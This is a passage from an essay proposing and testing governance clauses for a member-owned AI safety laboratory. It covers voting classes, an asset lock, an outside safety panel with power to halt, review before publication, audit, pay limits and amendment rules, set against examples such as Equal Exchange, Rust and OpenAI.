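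A new cooperative could list in its founding document specific things it will not do, as CERN's convention does by barring military work. Such promises are easier to check than a promise to benefit humanity, which rules out almost nothing. OpenAI's mission once had more specific parts, but the company removed them over several years. The founders may also rule out something useful. For example, if a cooperative promised not to build models beyond the public frontier, and a kind of deception appeared only in such models, it could study that deception only in other organisations' models.

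> **Members and votes.** Staff elect four of the nine directors, organisations that use the research elect two, and a public panel elects three. Each member has one vote within a class. An independent body chooses the 30 people on the public panel by lot every two years, and the laboratory pays them for their time. Nobody votes on a decision in which they have a personal financial interest.

If only the staff voted, everyone else would depend on their goodwill. With this board, the staff's directors need at least one other director to agree with them. Hansmann's theory predicts that owners with different interests will disagree more than owners who want the same thing. French SCICs already give separate votes to different classes of member. A lottery held in one country would leave out most of the people whom AI affects. Paying 30 people $300 a day for ten days a year would cost $90,000,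 and they would need help to understand the research.

> **Asset lock.** If the laboratory closes or sells its assets, members and investors get back no more than they put in, plus any interest due. The rest goes to the first charity listed in these rules that is willing to accept it. A sale of the laboratory or its models needs the votes of three-quarters of all staff and a majority of each of the other classes.

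Giving a cooperative's leftover assets to charity instead of its members removes the windfall that led building society members to vote for conversion. The by-laws of Equal Exchange (2010), an American worker cooperative that imports coffee and chocolate from small farmers, contain a similar rule. If it dissolved, the cooperative would pay its debts, repay its investors and its members' capital accounts, then give the rest to another fair-trade organisation of its board's choice. Fixing a list of recipients in advance would stop directors from choosing a charity that they also run. The main drawback is that the laboratory would find it harder to raise money.

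> **Limit on dependence.** From its fifth year, the laboratory gets no more than a quarter of its yearly income from any one source, counting donated computing at its market price. It keeps enough money in reserve to buy six months of computing from another supplier if its main one withdraws. No funder or supplier may vote or appoint a director.

This guards against the kind of hold Microsoft had over OpenAI as its supplier of computing. Limits on one company's votes are common in open-source software. The leadership council of the programming language Rust takes at most two people from the same company (Huss, 2025, *Leadership Council September 2025 Representative Selections*). The separate foundation that funds Rust gives each top-paying member a board seat but reserves five for the project's own representatives (Rust Foundation, *Membership Overview Deck*). A limit on money is harder to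 keep. A laboratory that used $1 million of computing a month would need a reserve of $6 million. A new laboratory may also have only one funder, so the clause allows four years to find others.

> **Power to halt.** Five outsiders with no financial interest in the laboratory form a safety panel. Three universities listed in these rules appoint them for single six-year terms. Any three panellists can halt a training run, or the release or transfer of a model, for 90 days, and any four can renew the halt. The panellists publish their reasons. Neither the directors nor the members can vote to lift a halt.

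A higher voting threshold would not be enough, since nearly all of OpenAI's staff opposed its board in 2023. OpenAI's safety committee can stop a release, but the Foundation shares most of its directors with the company. American rules for research on people offer a better precedent. The US health department's *Title 45 CFR Part 46 Protection Of Human Subjects* requires federally funded studies to get approval from an ethics board with at least one outside member. University officials cannot overrule the board's rejection of a study, though they can reject one it has approved. The board can also suspend a study that causes unexpected serious harm.

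A safety panel could make mistakes that nobody inside the laboratory could correct. The law may also prevent directors from giving away their final authority. If so, the founders might need to give the panel its power through a golden share or a contract.

**Review before publication.** Two reviewers from outside the project read every finding within 30 days. If neither objects, the authors may publish. If either thinks the finding could help someone cause severe harm, it goes to the safety panel, which has another 60 days to clear it, remove details, limit who sees it or withhold it. A decision to withhold lapses after a year unless the panel renews it.

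Researchers who have spent a year on a discovery are poorly placed to judge whether it is too dangerous to publish, and publication cannot be undone. Resolution already plans to check its work for possible misuse. University ethics boards would not make this check, because under federal rules they should not consider the long-range effects of applying the knowledge. If the laboratory produced 150 findings a year and two reviewers spent a day on each, the reviews would take 300 working days, more than one researcher works in a year.

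> **Audit.** Each year an outside auditor checks whether the laboratory has followed these rules. The public panel chooses the auditor, who serves for at most five years and may see any record and question any employee. The auditor publishes the report within 60 days, leaving out only details that the safety panel considers dangerous.

METR needed Anthropic's permission to examine the company's data. A cooperative's auditor would have a right to examine its data, and the managers would not choose what to redact. An auditor who understood the research would be expensive, and one more person would know the cooperative's secrets.

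**Dissent and disputes.** A member may publish a signed dissent from any decision, after the usual review. Anyone may report a danger to the safety panel, the auditor or a regulator, and nobody may lose pay, work or membership for doing so in good faith. Penalties for breaking the rules rise from a warning to loss of access, suspension and expulsion. Before expelling a member, the laboratory must give them written reasons and a hearing in front of people with no part in the dispute.

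Without such protection, a researcher who objects may have to resign and so lose her vote in the cooperative. Equal Exchange already gives members written notice and the right to a hearing before it dismisses them. Graduated penalties would also fill the gap that Garrido-Merchán found in AI projects. The drawback is that a careless researcher might keep her job for months, so managers should be able to cut off her access to dangerous models on the first day while continuing to pay her.

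> **Pay.** The board sets salaries within published bands, and the highest salary is no more than five times the lowest. Nobody receives equity or a bonus that depends on a release or sale.

This should prevent staff from having a large financial stake in a risky decision, as OpenAI's staff had in 2023. Equal pay would go too far. Lund (2026), in *Equal Exchange*, reports that the cooperative once paid everyone the same, which meant above-market wages in the warehouse and below-market wages in the office. It abandoned equal pay as it grew, and its highest salary is now less than five times the lowest. Under the same limit, a laboratory whose lowest salary was $70,000 could pay its best researchers just under $350,000, and the Uruguayan evidence suggests that some of them would leave for higher pay.

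A small profit share would probably do little harm, because few people would release a dangerous model for a few thousand dollars. Equal Exchange divides 40% of its surplus among members by hours worked, and the average payment over 20 years was about $3,700.

> **Amendments.** Most changes to these rules need two-thirds of the votes cast, with at least 60% of members taking part. Changes to the purpose, the asset lock, the power to halt or this clause also need the votes of three-quarters of all staff and a majority of every other class of members, plus the written consent of the guardian, an outside charity. Members review all the rules after three years, and every five years after that.

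A new cooperative could require an outside body's consent to amend its bylaws. Anthropic's leaders could drop their promise to pause when it became inconvenient, and READ-COOP's members can change its legal form at a second meeting regardless of turnout. Equal Exchange requires a 60% quorum and a two-thirds vote at members' meetings, but its list of past by-law changes includes several made by its board. The PyTorch Foundation, which supports a widely used AI software library, cannot amend its charter without the consent of the larger Linux Foundation. California also lets a charity's bylaws require an outsider's consent to amendments.

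With a high threshold, 26 of the 100 staff could block a change that everybody else wanted. The guardian might also refuse unreasonably or close down, so the rules should name a successor. A fixed review date at least makes members look for faults before a crisis, much as the Inference Cooperative's limit of 50 members forced its founder to give up power on time.

### Which clauses organisations have tried

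Most of these ideas are in use somewhere, but apparently no organisation has combined them, and few have been tried under the pressures of an AI laboratory.

| Clause | Tried | Untested |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | CERN's ban on military work | A permanent promise to stay behind the AI frontier |
| Members and votes | Separate voting classes in French SCICs | Directors elected by people chosen by lot |
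| Asset lock | Equal Exchange; British community benefit societies | A lock on a laboratory with a very valuable model |
| Limit on dependence | Rust's limit on council members from one company | A limit on computing from one supplier |
| Power to halt | University ethics boards | A halt against the wishes of voting members |
| Review before publication | Misuse checks by the researchers' own organisation | Binding decisions by an outside panel |
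| Audit | METR's work at Anthropic, by invitation | An auditor chosen by members of the public |
| Dissent and disputes | Equal Exchange's hearings | Published dissents about secret research |
| Pay | Equal Exchange's narrow pay range | The same range in competition with frontier labs |
| Amendments | PyTorch Foundation's outside consent | Outside consent in a member-owned laboratory |

### Where the clauses conflict

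A safety laboratory is useful only if others can use its findings, but its reviewers may have good reason to keep some findings secret. Suppose researchers discover a cheap way to remove the safeguards from a popular model. Criminals can use the method the same day it is published, but if the researchers tell nobody, the developer cannot fix the fault and somebody else may find it.

Computer security researchers usually tell the developer about a flaw first and publish later, often after 90 days. This works for a model that runs only on its developer's computers, but it works badly for open weights because nobody can repair the copies people have already downloaded. The panel could warn future developers privately, but it might have to keep renewing its decision to withhold the details for as long as people used the old copies.

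The power to halt is in conflict with members' votes and with Ostrom's principle of collective choice. A vote at Equal Exchange helps explain why members should not always have the last word. In 2008 its board was considering buying Oke, a fair-trade banana company whose American business was losing hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. The board could have decided alone, but it asked the members because their money was at risk. According to Lund, 70% of the members voted for the purchase, 10% voted against and the rest did not vote. The banana business now makes a profit.

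The board reasoned that people who bear a risk should decide whether to take it. A laboratory's members have a much weaker claim to decide on a release if the danger falls mainly on people outside it. But those people do not elect the safety panel either, so Jesse Fried's complaint that mission boards answer to nobody also applies to the panel. The clause limits the panel's power by letting it stop things but not start them, and by requiring more votes for a long halt than a short one. A mistaken delay is usually easier to correct than a mistaken release, except when the delayed work would have fixed a dangerous model already in use.

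The asset lock makes fundraising harder, but Equal Exchange has raised money with one in place. It has sold nonvoting shares since 1989, and more than 500 people now hold about $17 million of them. Dividends have averaged 5%, according to GreenMoney's *Equal Exchange Turns 40*. In an article for Fifty by Fifty, the cooperative reported that plenty of investors and lenders accepted the lock.

A laboratory would find it harder to raise money this way. Equal Exchange took ten years to raise its first $1 million, and $17 million would pay for only about an eighth of a training run at California's 10²⁶-operation threshold. A 5% dividend on $17 million is $850,000 a year. A company with $74 million in sales can afford this, but a laboratory that gives away its results would have to find the money elsewhere. The Collective Intelligence Project has a similar concern about purpose trusts, because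 investors are wary of them and taking on debt or equity usually requires positive cash flow. A laboratory with an asset lock would do better to seek grants and public computing.

### Four test cases

#### A buyout offer

Suppose a technology company offers $2 billion for the laboratory, which must repay $20 million to its lenders and investors. The remaining $1.98 billion would go to a charity on the list, so none of the researchers would profit from the sale. The buyer would need 75 staff votes, a majority in each of the other classes and the safety panel's approval to transfer the models. According to SOCAP Global, Equal Exchange constantly received bids from private equity firms and never considered them.

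The buyer might offer jobs to staff to win their votes, but the rule on financial interests would then bar anyone with an offer from voting. At Catalyst Cooperative, disqualified members do not count towards the number of votes required. If the laboratory copied this rule, a buyer could offer jobs to its 90 strongest opponents and let the other ten decide. Requiring approval from three-quarters of all staff would prevent this, because the buyer would still need 75 votes.

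The members might still want to sell for unselfish reasons, because the charity would receive more than three times the combined funding of the outside projects compared earlier, which could pay for a lot of safety research. The clauses allow a sale but make it difficult. They do not stop the company from hiring the researchers instead, and California generally does not enforce agreements not to work for a competitor.

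#### Free computing for exclusive access

In its sixth year, the laboratory has an income of $10 million. A cloud company offers another $15 million a year in computing, in return for two years' exclusive access to its models. This would be 60% of the new total of $25 million. If x is the largest donation the laboratory could accept under the 25% limit, then

x = 0.25 × (10 + x)

which gives about $3.3 million. It could not grant exclusive access for any amount, because the purpose clause forbids it.

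The laboratory should make sure that nobody can sign a large computing contract before the members hear of it. At Equal Exchange, the president's contracts are binding and members cannot reverse them. A laboratory could require a board vote for any large computing contract and tell suppliers about this rule in writing.

By refusing, the laboratory would give up $11.7 million of computing a year, even if the company accepted the smaller deal, and might have to abandon some experiments. But if it moved most of its work to the company's computers, it would struggle to refuse worse terms two years later. AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* describes plans for a shared frontier model that would use its technical design as well as its contracts to avoid this problem, which the organisers call "capture". Each participant would keep its own data and version of the model, so a partner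 that changed strategy could not take them away. In May 2026 the organisers were still working out how to govern the project.

#### A safety method that also improves capabilities

The laboratory discovers a training method that makes deception easier to detect and cuts the computing needed to train a model by 30%. A company could use the method to train a model with 43% more effective computing on the same budget. The researchers want to publish, but one of the two reviewers objects, so the finding goes to the safety panel.

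The panel would first ask whether the laboratory could publish the part that detects deception without the part that saves computing. If not, the laboratory could share the method privately with the frontier labs, which need it most but would also use it to build more powerful models. Or it could withhold the method, though this would delay others only briefly if another laboratory was about to discover it. Frontier labs have strong reasons to look for such a large saving, so a delay of many years seems unrealistic. A shorter delay might still give the laboratory time to test whether the safety benefit holds in larger models.

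People still have to make this judgment, but the clauses prevent the authors from making it alone and set a date for reconsidering a decision to withhold. A researcher who thought the panel was wrong could publish a dissent but not describe the method, so outsiders would find it hard to tell who was right.

#### A majority for releasing dangerous weights

Finally, suppose 80 of the 100 staff vote to release a model's weights, and the board agrees. Reviewers think the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The safety panel votes four to one to stop the release for 90 days.

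The members could train a new version without the dangerous knowledge, or offer the existing model through a website with safeguards and keep the weights private. They could not lift the halt, even with 95 votes. The 80 supporters would be enough for the staff's part of an amendment, but they would still need approval from the other classes and the guardian. Renewing the halt after 90 days would take four of the five panellists' votes. Four had supported it, so if one of them changed her mind and the fifth did not change sides, the release could go ahead.

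The laboratory should store the weights so that copying them out takes two people, one of whom the panel appoints, because a written rule would not stop an angry researcher from uploading them. Garrido-Merchán similarly treats technical controls as a way to enforce rules, alongside licences and social norms.

The disappointed researchers could also resign and train a similar model elsewhere. The computing for a model like Marin's Snowball would cost them a few hundred thousand dollars, so a halt might delay such a release by only a few months. A halt would protect much better against the release of a model that cost $100 million to train.
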